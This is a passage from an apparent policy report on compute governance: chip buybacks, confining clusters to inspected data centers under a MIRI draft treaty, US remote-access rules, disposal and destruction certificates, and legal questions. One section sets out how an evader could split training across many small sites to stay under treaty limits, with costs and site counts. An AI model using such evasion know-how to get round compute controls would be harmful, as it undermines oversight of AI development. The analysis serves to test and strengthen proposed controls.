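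Scher and colleagues rate these payments as very useful for finding domestic clusters of about 16 to 100 H100e, which are the hardest to find, and somewhat useful at 1,000. They don't rely on payments for clusters of 10,000 or more, which inspectors can usually find and monitor in place. The draft allows up to two years to register the smallest clusters, and a cash offer could bring some owners forward sooner. Sixteen second-hand H100s would cost about $296,000 at the March 2026 price.

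The draft also suggests buying broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Owners could not sell the parts without permission, so the payment would replace some of their lost income and give them a reason to report a broken chip instead of keeping it.

Payments would be less useful for checking on another country. Scher and colleagues rate them only somewhat useful for international verification at any size. A government hiding a training project from its rivals would have no reason to sell them the chips.

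### What the industry already offers

Companies already buy, lease and refurbish AI hardware. Server makers such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise lease equipment and take back old machines for resale or recycling. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported on a $20 billion deal in which a separate company would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to the AI developer xAI. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, a marketplace for reserved GPU capacity, opened a separate marketplace that matches buyers with suppliers of used and refurbished GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Demand is mostly for H100s and A100s.

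Refurbishers usually pass working chips on to other users, while a governance program would aim to take them out of use. But refurbishers already know how to test, price and safely move chips. A government could pay them to accept chips on its behalf, as New Zealand did with gun dealers in its gun buyback. It paid 43 dealers NZ$50 for each application, and they collected about 11% of the guns. A government could also ask refurbishers to report serial numbers, which would help keep a registry up to date.

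### Could a trade-in increase total computing power?

Trade-in credit makes new chips cheaper, so it could speed up the growth that some supporters of chip governance want to slow. A B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e). If 100,000 owners each traded one H100 for one B200, they would give up 100,000 H100e and receive 250,000. Reuter and Mouzos raise a similar concern about gun buybacks, since owners can sell guns they no longer want and buy better ones.

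The increase would be smaller while new chips are scarce. If Nvidia can already sell every B200 it makes, trade-in credit mostly changes who gets them, and total capacity falls by the 100,000 H100e that the government takes. Over several years, though, extra demand would encourage chipmakers to build more. The total would also rise if the traded-in H100s went back on the market.

Replacing an H100 that nobody can check with a faster chip that officials can locate may be worthwhile if the goal is to enforce export controls. But if the goal is to halt AI development, it would be counterproductive unless officials also controlled what the new chips could do.

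One remedy is to require owners to hand in as much computing power as they receive, which would mean five H100s for every two B200s. At second-hand prices, the five H100s are worth $92,500 and the two B200s $74,000, so the government would have to add $18,500 in cash to the new chips. Together, the chips and cash would cost the government $18,500 per H100, the same as buying it for cash, but total computing power would not fall.

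## Could old chips be allowed only in inspected data centers?

If a government only wants to know what old chips are doing, it can confine them instead of buying them. Owners keep legal title and use their chips over a network, but the hardware must stay in a declared building that inspectors can enter.

Confinement limits where chips can be kept, while licensing cloud providers means that companies need permission to rent out chips, and customer checks require them to find out who is renting. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a shell company. An inspector could count all 1,000 chips without learning who was using them. A customer check might reveal who owned the shell company, but it wouldn't show whether the provider had another 500 chips in a warehouse.

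### The MIRI plan

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes confinement in the most detail. It covers any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, their servers are connected by fast links, or they work together on a job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, even if their owner never connected them.

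The memory limit covers some older hardware that falls below the speed limit. A cluster of 120 V100s is slightly slower than 16 H100s, but it has at least 1,920 gigabytes of memory, so the treaty would cover it.

Each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It could not spread the chips across more sites than inspectors could monitor. Moving chips afterward would require at least 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move. Emergency moves could go ahead first, with notice given as soon as practicable.

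Data centers above 10,000 H100e would normally stay where they are, under the same owners, once inspectors had secured them. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into larger facilities. The draft has no general rule for clusters between those sizes, so governments would probably have to decide case by case.

Inspectors would also check how people used the chips. The draft lists cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared jobs as possible methods. Operators might have to connect chips with slow cables, because training a model requires much faster links than running a finished one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a chip was doing, the operator would have to switch it off, though the owner could keep title to it.

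Scher and colleagues don't consider relocation too burdensome, since cloud customers already use chips in other people's buildings. The comparison is fair for everyday use, but a cloud customer who dislikes the arrangement can buy a server and keep it in the office. The treaty would prevent that for anything above 16 H100e.

### 120 days or two years?

The draft also has a staged timetable, which starts with the largest clusters because they are the easiest to find and could break the training limits fastest.

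| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e | Inspectors go to known data centers, most of which keep running |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e | Officials trace server sales and interview people who build data centers |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e | Owners move clusters below 1,000 H100e, with inspectors accompanying major transfers |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e | Officials look for the remaining small clusters |

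The treaty's deadlines conflict. The main text requires governments to locate and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. A government that took the full two years could be in breach of the treaty for about 20 months.

One way to reconcile the two deadlines would be to give owners 120 days to report their chips and officials two years to find owners who didn't. This would fit the appendix, which expects owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100. But the treaty's 120-day deadline also covers finding and moving the chips, so negotiators would need to change its wording.

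Even 120 days may be too short for large-scale moves. Scher and colleagues expect officials could locate large data centers within days or weeks, but moving smaller clusters could take longer because the receiving facilities might have to expand. They want governments to prepare these facilities before the treaty takes effect. However, a slower schedule gives owners and governments more time to hide chips.

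### Why the limit is 16 chips

The limit comes from how long a small cluster would take to train a model. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many 8-bit operations. The draft assumes 8-bit training at half the chip's top speed, so the two factors cancel out. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

Dividing 10^22 operations by this speed gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 operations takes 100 times as long, or two years. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

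| H100s | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban new models above 10^24. An owner with 16 unmonitored H100s could easily exceed the first threshold but would need two years to reach the second. Scher and colleagues consider a run that long impractical.

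The limit gives much less protection against changes to existing models. The draft bans further training of those models above 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s could reach in 73 days. Anyone can download many powerful models, so someone could break the treaty by training one of them further, without owning a covered cluster.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. This is one reason the draft would also restrict AI research. Without such restrictions, a confinement rule would soon have to cover single servers.

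### Splitting a cluster among several sites

An owner could keep 16 H100s in each of several buildings and have them train one model together. If linking the sites caused no loss of speed, two would reach 10^24 operations in a year and ten would reach it in 73 days. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to get under the limit, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were part of one cluster.

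Training one model across several sites used to be impractical because internet connections were much slower than the links inside a modern data center, which carry 400 gigabits a second or more. With a newer method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps, then sends the other sites a compressed record of how its copy has changed. The sites average the changes, update their copies and continue. A connection of 100 megabits a second, slower than the average American home download speed, can be enough.

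Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance*, simulated how much hardware an evader would need if no site had more computing speed than 16 H100s. Rahman also works at MIRI, so the institute is testing its own proposal. The simulation allows about two years of training and finds the cheapest setup for each target, including the cost of servers and networking.

| Training computation | Comparison | Sites | Chips | Memory per site | Hardware cost |
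|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the MIRI draft | 2 | 32 H100s | 1,280 GB | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 GH200s | 2,304 GB | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU AI Act | 34 | 544 GH200s | 2,304 GB | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 4,000 GB | $441 million |
| 10^26 | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 1,280 GB | $3.8 billion |

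The GH200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. The EU and California thresholds trigger safety and reporting duties for developers; only the MIRI draft would ban training.

The $1.6 million result is less surprising than it sounds, because the draft's arithmetic already allows a single site to reach 10^24 operations in two years. The results for 7 and 34 sites are more worrying. At the simulated pace, 34 sites would pass 10^24 operations in about 74 days, using 544 chips that would fit easily in a small data center.

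Spreading the work out wastes computation. With 34 sites, the copies of the model drift apart between updates, and training is only 37% as efficient as normal. The table already allows for this loss, so the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match 10^25 at a single site. Limited memory also forces the evader to train a smaller model than is ideal, so the result would be about as good as a model trained with 6.4 × 10^24 operations in one well-designed cluster. Rahman estimates that distributed training at this scale costs around three times as much as using a single site, an expense that a determined evader might accept even though a law-abiding company would avoid it.

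These figures are more reliable for small numbers of sites than for large ones. The largest published training run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the MIRI limit, and the experiments behind the efficiency estimates used up to 16 copies of a model. The results for two and seven sites are therefore close to what researchers have already done. The result for 4,706 sites extrapolates very far beyond that work, and Rahman acknowledges large uncertainty above 10^26 operations. The simulation also assumes that the evader has enough good training data and can keep the project secret for two years.

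### Would a memory limit stop it?

Rahman recommends limiting memory as well as speed. The draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes would rule out the sites with GH200s and A100s in the table. A memory limit would be especially useful against legacy chips. Rahman finds that the 80-gigabyte A100 is often the evader's best choice because it is cheap, plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. The speed limit alone allows 50 A100s at one site, but the memory limit allows only 16, equal to about 5 H100s, so an evader would need roughly three times as many sites for the same computing speed.

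H100s would still be a problem, because 16 of them have exactly the permitted amount of memory. In Rahman's simulation, 23 sites with 16 H100s each, connected at 300 megabits a second, reach 10^25 operations using $18.6 million of hardware in total. The resulting model would be worse than the one trained on GH200s, but training it would still take ten times the computation the treaty allows.

Officials would have trouble finding the sites from outside. Each would use about as much electricity as two or three car chargers and less than 40 megabits a second of internet traffic. The evader could encrypt that traffic and send it at irregular times. Capping internet speeds would hurt ordinary customers long before it stopped the training. Rahman instead favors chip tracking and whistleblower programs, since an evader still has to buy hundreds of chips and hire people to run them.

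Exempting small owners makes a registry much easier to run, but distributed training is a strong argument against exempting them completely. A reasonable compromise would be to register every data center accelerator and confine only the larger clusters to inspected data centers. A person with one H100 would fill in a form, and officials could notice if the same buyer was behind 34 sites. The MIRI draft calls only for reasonable efforts by governments to monitor sales and detect new clusters, partly because Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain.

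### The cost of moving 1,000 chips

A company with 1,000 H100s has about 125 servers. They need 1.25 megawatts of power, or about 1.6 megawatts with cooling if that adds 30%. At four servers per rack, they would fill 32 racks. Many older buildings can't supply the 40 kilowatts each rack would need, so the servers would need more racks there.

The estimate below uses the same rent and hosting costs as the buyback example. The other assumptions are illustrative.

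| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, transport and installation | $3,000 per server | $375,000 |
| Networking | Owner replaces a tenth of the equipment | $940,000 |
| Downtime | Two weeks without rent | $550,000 |
| Old site | Three months of hosting still owed | $1,530,000 |
| Total | | $3,395,000 |

The networking figure comes from Rahman's cost model, in which joining servers into a cluster adds 23% to their price. For 1,000 H100s, the networking equipment would cost about $9.4 million. If the new building's layout made all of it unusable, the total cost of the move would rise to nearly $12 million.

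Moving a chip costs about $3,400, less than a sixth of the $22,000 buyback. That is still about 18% of the chip's second-hand price, and somebody has to pay it whether or not the law entitles owners to compensation. A 40-gigabyte A100 is worth $1,900, so moving one could easily cost more than the chip itself, and many owners would sell or scrap theirs instead.

Each month the chips are offline costs the owner another $1.2 million in lost rent, so a government should not order chips out of one building before space is ready in another. If the host had to build that space at, say, $10 million a megawatt, it would spend $16 million, almost as much as the second-hand value of the chips. The host could recover this over many years, but not from these chips, which might be worth little in five years.

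Power could be a tighter limit than money. If a fifth of the 2.5 million H100e with no named owner were in clusters that had to move, moving them would cost about $1.7 billion at the same rate. Within 120 days, they would also need buildings with about 625 megawatts of spare power, before cooling. The move would free the electricity they use now, but often in office basements and university machine rooms, where large data centers couldn't use it.

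### Offline users, hospitals and universities

Remote use doesn't work for an air-gapped system, which its owner keeps off outside networks for security. A defense contractor that moved its chips to a shared data center and connected to them over the internet would lose that protection. Making the contractor's own building a declared facility and sending inspectors there would be better. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. But a country could label many buildings sensitive, and a rival would most expect to find a secret project at such sites.

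Hospitals are an easier case in some ways. Many already store patient records with outside cloud companies, so moving the hardware doesn't necessarily create a new privacy problem. They do need a backup for urgent work when the connection fails. A hospital could use a small local server for emergency scans and send research jobs to the declared site, but the treaty's rule against splitting clusters, as written, might not allow this. A hospital with 24 H100s that kept eight and moved 16 could appear to be trying to evade the limit.

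Checks on how owners use their chips raise harder questions about confidential data. If inspectors repeat a training job to confirm what it was, they may need the patient records or trade secrets that went into it. For training runs above 10^22 operations, the draft requires supervised access to all code and data, with access logs, and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away. Those rules reduce the risk of theft, but inspectors can still remember what they saw. For work that involves only running a finished model, officials could rely on slow cables and power measurements without examining the data. The draft also allows exemptions from the training limits for medical technology, but these wouldn't let a hospital keep a large cluster in an undeclared building.

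For universities, the main problem could be cost. A department that keeps 100 H100s in its own machine room may pay nothing directly for space or power. Commercial hosting at $0.70 an hour per chip would cost it about $613,000 a year. Several universities could instead share one declared facility, perhaps at an existing supercomputing center. Researchers who study the hardware itself would still have to travel there to change cables, cooling or firmware.

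### Dependence on a few hosts

Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and requiring old chips to stay in inspected data centers could give them control over many of the remaining chips. A small cloud company might have to keep its servers in a building owned by a larger competitor, which could raise the rent or learn how busy the chips were. One power failure or cyberattack could also stop many owners' work at once.

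Governments could reduce the commercial risk by approving independent hosts, limiting price increases and guaranteeing owners the right to move between declared sites. More sites would allow more competition but would also require more inspectors, making monitoring more expensive. The draft leans toward fewer sites, since its technical body could order further consolidation at any time.

The political risk is harder to reduce, because Scher and colleagues regard easy shutdown as an advantage. If a country breaks the treaty, others can more easily disable chips that are in a few known places. The same arrangement would let a government cut off a company or university it disliked. It would also help a government seize the chips for its own project, because they would already be in a few places. The draft requires a country that withdraws to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently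 unusable, but a country willing to break the treaty might ignore that requirement too.

### US rules on remote access

The United States doesn't confine chips to inspected buildings, but since November 19, 2026, it has restricted who can use some of them remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that export controls did not apply to providing computing power over the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Under that policy, a foreign data center could rent chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to import them.

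The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap by requiring the license described earlier when the customer or its parent company is based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Its limit of about 760 H100s is 47 times the one in the MIRI draft. At the draft's assumed speed, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around shipping restrictions by using chips in third countries, so the rule was not meant to catch every dangerous training run.

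The rule applies even to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data center in Malaysia bought H100s in 2024 for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company based in Beijing, it needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement applies even if the current holder had no part in the original export. Data centers that keep providing such services without a license after the February deadline would "face future export restrictions." That threat should work well on companies that want more American chips, but less well on others.

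Linked data centers count together, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a connected cluster between two of its buildings. But a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers and train across them with the methods Rahman describes. It is unclear whether the sites would then count as linked, and the providers might not know about one another.

Companies must check their customers carefully, including who owns or controls them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, so someone also has to check that a customer isn't using the same chips to train a language model. Neither check requires an inspector to visit the data center.

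The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. These reports could help officials track new chips, but they won't show where the older ones are.

The rule is in force, but the bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it. Congress is considering remote access separately, partly through the AI Overwatch Act. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June to let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. A provider that knowingly rented chips to such a customer would have little reason to tell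 the department. The Cloud Security Act is not among the chip measures agreed for the defense bill.

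## What should happen to a chip at the end of its life?

Someone else may end up using a retired accelerator, even a broken one, so a registry needs proof of what happened to each chip. Current disposal rules seldom provide that proof because they are meant to protect data and limit pollution.

### From the rack to the shredder

The university in the registry example retired a server with two working H100s and six broken ones. Its technicians would probably first wipe or crush the drives, which hold research data. A dealer would then collect the server, test the parts and sell those that worked. Some of the broken parts might go to a repair shop, and a recycler would shred the rest for metal or ship it abroad.

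| Stage | Usual record | How a working accelerator can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the rack | Owner's asset list, often one line per server | Closing that line also removes the chips that still work |
| Data wiping | Serial number of each drive | The accelerators have no entry |
| Resale or refurbishment | Dealer's invoice | The buyer is a broker who sells the chip on |
| Removal of parts | Parts inventory, if there is one | A workshop builds one working module from two broken ones |
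| Recycling | Weight received and materials recovered | Staff take valuable chips out before shredding |
| Export | Value and product category, or weight of waste | The exporter describes working chips as scrap |

Morgan Stanley's wealth management business lost control of thousands of old devices after it hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to clear them out. The movers sold servers and drives to another company, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them. In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the business $35 million for failing to protect the data, not for losing the hardware.

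Sorting retired parts by eye is unreliable. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) presents 328,000 labeled photographs of data center hardware. Two people looking at the same photograph agreed on the type of part only 74% of the time, though the test deliberately included many difficult images. A model trained on the collection identified 64% of the test images correctly, but only 42% of those from marketplaces and auctions. Officials therefore can't yet rely on software to spot accelerators in online listings, and a recycler should scan each part's label instead of trusting a description.

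### Repairing banned chips in China

The best evidence that broken accelerators return to use comes from China, where Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace its restricted chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small companies that repair them instead, which is legal in China. They mostly fix H100s and A100s. One company can repair up to 500 AI chips a month, and another up to 200. The first has a test room with space for 256 servers.

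The first company charges between $1,400 and $2,800 a chip, and the second charges about 10% of the original price. Second-hand H100s sell for $18,500. If a workshop expects to fix half the dead H100s it buys and spends $2,800 on each attempt, it can pay up to $6,450 apiece and still break even.

Together, the two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year, which is more than one might expect to fail. If smuggled chips in China failed at the same rate as the H100s in the Delta supercomputer, 0.82% a year, there would be about 5,400 failures a year, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e. The companies may have advertised capacity they didn't use, and some repairs are as minor as replacing a fan. But their customers' chips may also fail more often than Delta's, since industry sources told Reuters that some had been running around the clock for years.

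Refusing to service a chip makes it more expensive to keep but doesn't take it out of use. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without the company's support a "nonstarter, both technically and economically," but the trade in repairing them suggests that some owners keep using them anyway.

### What existing rules record

The main American guidance on wiping data is SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The July draft of its latest revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), explains that the security concern is the recorded data, not the device that holds it, and advises most organizations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power. An H100's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a company could follow this advice carefully and ignore its accelerators.

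The certificate in the draft is still a good model for chips. It records the manufacturer, model, serial number, method used, where the device went next (if known), and the signature of the person who checked the work. But two of the three approved methods, "clear" and "purge," usually leave the device usable, so a certificate doesn't always mean the device was destroyed. Organizations may skip the certificate for large batches of devices holding data of very low confidentiality.

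Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025, replacing the 2014 edition. According to NIST's announcement, the new edition shifts from hands-on instructions to organization-wide programs and leaves most technical details to other standards. None of the changes listed in the announcement would require owners to account for processors.

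Certified recyclers have somewhat broader duties. Under the two main American programs, R2 and e-Stewards, auditors check how a recycler handles equipment and which companies receive its material. The recycler must generally track data storage devices individually but can record much other equipment by batch or weight.

International rules mainly govern where waste goes. Since January 1, 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on waste shipments, has required the importing country's consent for all electronic waste. Previously, it covered only hazardous electronic waste. The paperwork describes the type and quantity of waste but doesn't list each processor. Working equipment sold for reuse generally doesn't count as waste, so a dealer can ship tested H100s without this consent. The United States has never ratified the convention, but U.S. export controls apply to used chips.

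The European Union sets its collection and recycling targets for electronics by weight. Exporters of used equipment must show that it works, and their test records include a type number if the equipment has one. That number identifies the model, so it can't show which of two chips of the same model left the country.

Weight is a particularly poor way to track accelerators. Nvidia's server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and the eight processor packages probably make up less than 1% of that. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a European disposal company that reported reusing or recycling 81% of the mass of the servers it collected. That figure would have been about the same if someone had removed every processor package from those servers.

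### Treating a broken chip as a working one

Several researchers want registries to track chips until they are destroyed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a record for advanced chips that runs from fabrication to data center to destruction. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for "verified decommissioning" of any chip that its owner declares inoperable or obsolete, to prevent quiet resale. It compares this to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. The paper gives the idea one sentence in its discussion of export controls, and doesn't explain who would verify the disposal or whether an obsolete chip that still works would have to be destroyed.

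The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter and more specific. Broken, surplus and retired chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body had arranged for their destruction to be certified. An owner with 14 working H100s and four broken ones would therefore count as having 18, which is over the treaty's limit of 16.

The draft treaty also bans destroying chips without oversight, because a government could otherwise hide 10,000 chips and claim to have crushed them. Its ban on unauthorized salvage would stop a workshop from combining broken modules, but it would also deprive legitimate repairers of spare parts.

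The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an unwritten annex. Its disposal rule appears to cover every AI chip, but the treaty's register lists only chips in clusters above the limit. The owner of a single dead A100 might therefore need official supervision to throw away an unregistered chip. Local collection points would be more practical for small owners.

### Which parts to destroy

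*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the main parts of an accelerator as the compute chiplets that do the calculations, the memory chiplets, and the interposer that connects them. All three sit in one package a few centimeters across, so a press could crush them together. Breaking the compute chiplets also destroys any secret key used for location checks.

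Destroying a processor is easier than destroying data. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft warns against shredding storage devices unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because someone with a good laboratory might recover information from the fragments. A processor, by contrast, won't run once it is cracked in half. But the press must break every compute chiplet, and newer chips such as the B200 have two.

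Recyclers can recover most of the rest of the server. The ordinary processors, memory modules, power supplies and network cards are useful in other machines, as are the drives once they are wiped. The circuit board under the accelerator is a harder case, because a repairer could use it to revive another accelerator. A registry could let licensed repairers buy these boards and require everyone else to destroy them. Recyclers can still extract metals from crushed hardware, including gold, silver, palladium and tantalum, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The hardware can also contain lead, cadmium and mercury, so crushing must happen at a properly equipped site.

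Future chips might not need crushing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that respond to tampering by deleting the key they need to start or by blowing internal fuses. A maker could offer the same function for retiring chips. Blowing the fuses would be safer, since somebody might have kept a copy of the key.

### Issuing a destruction certificate

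In a workable procedure, the university would report eight H100s as retired and scan their serial numbers before the chips leave the building. The registry would mark the six broken chips as awaiting destruction, and the two working ones would move to the dealer's account in the usual way. The broken chips would travel in a sealed container to an approved recycler, which would scan them again on arrival and report any that are missing.

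An inspector compares each chip's label with the registry entry. If the chip still starts, the inspector can also read its electronic identity, which is much harder to fake than a label. This isn't possible with a dead chip, so the inspector has to look for signs that someone has swapped the label or the processor package. Anyone who passed off a cheaper chip as a dead H100 could secretly keep the real one.

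The inspector then watches the press break each package, signs a certificate listing the serial numbers and the destruction method, and sends it to the registry. The registry closes the six entries but keeps the serial numbers permanently. If one of those numbers later appears in a warranty claim or a location check, investigators know which recycler to visit.

The witness matters because the recycler has a strong motive to cheat. A hundred working H100s are worth $1.85 million second-hand, far more than anyone would pay to have them crushed. In a 2020 lawsuit, Apple accused a Canadian recycler, GEEP, of reselling at least 100,000 phones, tablets and watches that it had hired the company to dismantle. Apple had found many of the devices still connecting to mobile networks. GEEP blamed three employees. Resold accelerators would be harder to detect this way, because their new owner could keep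 them offline.

Processing broken chips should cost fairly little. Suppose a team of one inspector and one technician costs $1,500 a day and can process 50 chips, or $30 per chip. If 1% of the 19 million accelerators sold by the end of 2025 fail each year, 15 teams could process all 190,000 for about $5.7 million, excluding transport. If owners had to destroy a tenth of all accelerators every year, the program would need about 150 teams and $57 million.

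To save money, officials could witness only some of the destruction and require recyclers to keep the crushed packages from every batch in sealed, numbered bags for a few months. Inspectors could then visit unannounced and count them. Video alone wouldn't be enough, because a recycler could stage it.

Chemical weapons are the best precedent for this kind of verification. Scher and colleagues note that countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the 1997 treaty and have verifiably destroyed most. They converted the rest to peaceful uses under inspection. Destroying the declared weapons took until 2023, even though, unlike H100s, they had almost no resale value. Inspectors could confirm only the destruction of what countries had declared. Syria's declared stockpile was gone by 2016, but international investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017.

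### How much waste would this create?

Estimates of electronic waste from AI vary widely. *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2024) reports a study that put the waste from generative AI at 2,600 tonnes in 2023 and projected 400,000 to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030. *Expert Assessment* cites a separate estimate that data center growth could add 4.2 million tons between 2023 and 2030. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 and is on course for 82 million in 2030. The highest projection for generative AI is about 3% of that 2030 total.

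The top of the range looks too high. At 16 kilograms of server per chip, 2.5 million tonnes would mean discarding the equipment for about 150 million accelerators in one year, eight times as many as companies had sold by the end of 2025. The bottom of the range implies about 25 million, which is plausible if sales keep growing quickly.

Requiring owners to crush only the processor packages would add very little to these totals, because recyclers could still reuse the rest of the server. The environmental harm would come mainly from replacing chips that still worked. The Chinese study estimated that longer lifespans, reused modules and similar measures could avoid 16% to 86% of the waste, and compulsory destruction would hinder most of these measures.

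Running old chips can also increase carbon emissions. Cao and colleagues found that, with an average electricity supply, their second-hand V100s emitted about four times as much carbon per token as current hardware when running a small model, and more than 40 times as much with a 70-billion-parameter model. These figures include the emissions from making the chips. *GreenLLM* (2024) reaches a more favorable conclusion about reuse, but it divides the work between old and new GPUs instead of running everything on old ones. Reuse is therefore a good way to reduce waste, but it reduces emissions only with clean electricity or carefully chosen jobs.

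### Destruction or supervised reuse?

The strongest argument for reuse is that it gives researchers with small budgets hardware they can afford. Cao and colleagues' cluster of 128 used V100s would cost $22,000 today, which is barely enough to buy one second-hand H100. If owners had to crush every chip they retired, these researchers would lose this source of hardware, and people in poorer countries would be among the worst affected. Remote access to a shared data center could replace some of it, but not for people with unreliable internet connections.

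Exporting old chips also passes on the job of disposing of them. Only 11 African countries have national laws, policies or regulations on electronic waste, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Sellers could be required to take chips back when they fail, with a deposit to encourage returns. The deposit would have to be large for recent models, since a repair shop might pay thousands of dollars for a dead H100.

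A registry could still allow independent repair. Several American states have passed laws that help independent shops get parts and instructions for electronics, although some exclude equipment sold only to businesses. A chip rule could let any qualified shop register as a repairer, as long as it reported the serial numbers of the chips it received and returned. If only the manufacturer could do repairs, it could raise prices or refuse to fix older models to push customers to buy new ones.

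If the goal is to enforce export controls, supervised reuse makes more sense than destruction for working chips. The new owner registers the chip, accepts inspections and becomes responsible for its eventual disposal. Crushing 100,000 working H100s would destroy equipment worth $1.85 billion at second-hand prices. Broken chips that no registered repairer wants should be crushed, because they are worth little and someone could secretly repair them if they were left intact.

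Supporters of a halt to AI development have a better reason to destroy working chips, because a government that abandons a treaty could otherwise seize the ones in its monitored data centers. Even so, the MIRI draft would let most owners keep working chips under inspection, so the chips would remain available for permitted uses and for wider use if the restrictions are later lifted.

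## Can a government compel registration or retirement, and must it pay?

The US government can probably require owners to report their AI chips without paying them. If it takes chips for its own use, it almost certainly has to pay. The law is least settled for measures between these two, especially requirements that owners disable or destroy their chips.

A buyback avoids most of these problems because the owner agrees to sell. No court appears to have ruled on compulsory registration or retirement of AI chips, so the answers below are predictions based on cases about other property, such as raisins, eagle feathers and gun parts.

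| Measure | Main constitutional issue | Must the government pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Self-incrimination and trade secrets | No, if it keeps the data confidential |
| Inspection | Unreasonable searches | Probably not |
| Ban on resale | Regulatory taking | Probably not |
| Forced relocation | Regulatory taking | Probably not for recent chips, possibly for cheap ones |
| Disabling or destruction | Physical or regulatory taking | Uncertain |
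| Surrender for government use | Physical taking | Yes |

### Reporting

Congress can regulate goods that people trade across state lines, which should cover AI chips. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power reached even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use.

A registry based on the power to tax would be riskier, as a recent legal challenge to federal gun registration shows. The National Firearms Act of 1934 makes owners register machine guns, silencers and short-barreled rifles. Congress cut the tax on most of these items to zero from January 2026. In a lawsuit by gun groups, the government still defended registration under the taxing power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives*.

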